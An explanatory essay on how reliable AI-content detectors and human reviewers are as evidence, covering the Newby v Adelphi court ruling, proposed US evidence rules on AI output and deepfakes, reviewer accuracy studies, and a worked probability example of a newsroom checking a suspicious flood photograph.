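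Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, challenged an accusation of AI use in court. He had written an essay in November 2024 with help from a tutor in his support programme for autistic students. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby said he had used Grammarly but that AI had not written the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which reported a 0% chance of AI writing.

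The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then wrote to Newby, saying he had expected the office to reach its own decision and suggesting an appeal. The same officer rejected the appeal.

In January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. She also found that the university had ignored the two contrary detector results, denied Newby an adviser of his choice and made the appeal meaningless by giving it to the original decision-maker. The ruling concerns how Adelphi handled the evidence, and doesn't decide how accurate Turnitin is or who wrote the essay. Newsday notes that, according to the lawsuit, Adelphi relied only "in part" on detection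 software.

The contrary results mattered, although nobody knows the detectors' error rates on an essay like Newby's. Suppose that all three caught 75% of AI essays and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, and that AI had written one essay in ten. Turnitin's flag alone would make it 89% likely that AI wrote this one. One clean result would lower that to 68%, and two independent ones would lower it to 35%. There were reasons to discount the clean results, since Grammarly's detector checked for signs of Grammarly's own product and Grammarly has an interest in the answer. But if a wrong accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, even one clean result puts the probability well below the 90% threshold.

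### AI evidence in American courts

An American jury could be shown a detector's score without hearing from anyone who understands the detector. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets reliability standards for expert witnesses, but it doesn't clearly apply when the witness only uploaded the file and printed the result. Proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output to the same standards in such cases.

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft for further study. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

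The draft note lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case and whether independent evaluators have access to it. Many image detectors would have difficulty meeting both criteria, because compression makes them less accurate and some companies restrict outside testing.

The same committee's draft Rule 901(c) covers the opposite situation, in which one side claims that the other's video is a deepfake. The party making the claim would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the item. If it did, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The first step would stop lawyers from casting doubt on any recording just by calling it a deepfake. A detector's flag alone might not be enough evidence, because if fakes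 are as rare as in the first example, a flagged item has only a 38% chance of being fabricated.

Neither draft is close to becoming law. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium on both drafts for October, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

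Judges report few disputes over deepfakes, which is a fair reason to doubt that courts need a new rule yet. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had faced a challenge to evidence as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But the survey is weak evidence of how many fakes have been used in court, because judges can only report the ones that somebody challenged.

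### What a human reviewer adds

Turnitin recommends "further scrutiny and human judgement" before anyone penalises a student, and most institutions now have a similar rule. The value of human review depends a great deal on the medium and the reviewer.

Untrained people are poor at telling whether pictures, sound and video are AI-made. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 participants classified a mixture of real and AI-made items and were right 51.2% of the time, or 49.4% for images alone. They called 38.8% of the items with AI content fake, but also 35.4% of the authentic ones. Such a person's judgement that an item is fake therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, enough to raise a 10% suspicion to 11%.

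Participants could not look up where an item came from, so the result applies only to judging by eye and ear. Accuracy also depends on the pictures. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult ones, and its 165 users averaged 54%. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) used portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and its 1,664 participants averaged about 85%. Some generators probably give portraits a look that people have learned to recognise, and people may lose that advantage with the next version.

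Training people to spot AI-generated content helps somewhat. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026), a 30-minute lesson made American government analysts better at telling real images from AI ones. Participants in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) recognised 42% of AI images at first and 56% after seeing some examples, and got slightly better at recognising real ones. A general warning is less useful. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites evidence that warnings can make people call more genuine clips fake without helping them spot deepfakes.

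A good reviewer can do much better with text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to sort 300 articles into human and AI writing. Five annotators who often used AI for their own writing, but had no special training, got only one article wrong by majority vote, although some of the AI texts had been paraphrased or "humanized". The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and the annotators relied heavily on particular words, so they may need to refresh their skills as models' vocabulary changes. Few schools can put five such readers on every disputed essay. At the University of Melbourne, where the detector alone can't prove misconduct, a tutor told the student union, UMSU, that tutors get 30 minutes' pay per essay.

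Reviewers also have to reject the machine's verdict when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, some readers of ChatGPT's mistaken fact-checks failed to do this. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports the opposite mistake. A reviewer may therefore approve bad flags or throw out good ones, and merely requiring a human signature does not prevent either error.

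A reviewer is most useful when they record their own opinion before seeing the detector's score. In *Bridging the Gap*, people looking at everyday pictures correctly identified 58% of the AI images and wrongly suspected 20% of the real ones. If a detector's flag has left a 38% chance that a picture is AI-made, and a reviewer with those rates independently agrees, the chance rises to about 65%. If the reviewer has seen the score and just goes along with it, the chance stays at 38%, even though the file now contains two opinions. Designers often propose showing reviewers the suspicious parts of a picture or a measure of the detector's uncertainty, but *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have not yet established whether this helps.

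### A suspicious picture, checked from start to finish

The picture, the town and the answers in this example are invented. At eight in the morning, a local newspaper finds a post with a photograph of brown water reaching the platforms of Harwick station. The caption reads, "Harwick station this morning, flooded after they opened the dam." The editor will print the picture only if the chance that it is AI-made is below 10%, and call it a fake only if that chance is above 90%.

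A reporter saves the file, the post and the time, then asks four questions. Is the picture authentic? Does it show Harwick this morning? Was the station flooded? Did a dam release cause the flooding?

| What the reporter asked | Answer | What it changed | Chance that the picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many similar pictures in past storms were AI-made? | One in five | Set the starting point | 20% |
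| Do SynthID.com, OpenAI's site or a Content Credentials reader find a mark? | No | A little, since many fakes have no readable mark | 15% |
| Does a trained detector flag it? | Yes | A lot | 50% |
| Does a second, similar detector flag it? | Yes | Nothing, since both may react to the same compression | 50% |
| Does it look wrong to the editor? | The reflections seem odd | Almost nothing | 50% |
| Does a reverse image search find an earlier copy? | No | An old photograph is less likely, but a new fake would also have no earlier copy | 50% |
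| Does the building match known photographs of the station? | Yes | Another station is unlikely, but AI could have added the water | 50% |
| Will the person who posted it send the original file? | No reply by the deadline | Nothing yet | 50% |

The second row assumes that the three readers would find a mark in 30% of such fakes, and the third uses the detector rates from the first example, 75% and 13.3%. The reporter did not ask a chatbot about the picture, because its answer would not have changed the estimate without a tool result.

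The caption's claims need to be checked against separate sources. The rail operator reports on its website that it closed the station at six because of flooding, which supports the third claim. The water authority publishes every dam release, and its log shows none that week, so the fourth claim is false. Neither finding shows that the picture is genuine. Someone who wanted to blame the dam could have faked a photograph of a real flood or put a false caption on a genuine photograph.

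Trying another detector wouldn't change what the newspaper can print. Even if its errors were unrelated to the others', a third flag would raise the chance only to 85%, and a clean result would lower it only to 22%. The starting guess of one in five doesn't matter much either. Starting from 10%, the chance would end at 30%, and starting from 40%, it would end at 72%, both still between the two thresholds.

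The reporter stops checking when no check they can finish before the deadline could move the chance past either threshold. The record then reads: "Station flooded: supported. Dam release: false. Picture: authenticity not established; date and place not established." The newspaper reports the flood, corrects the rumour about the dam and leaves the picture out, without calling it fake. The reporter also writes down what would reopen the question, such as the original file with a valid camera credential or a photograph of the same water from somebody else on the platform.
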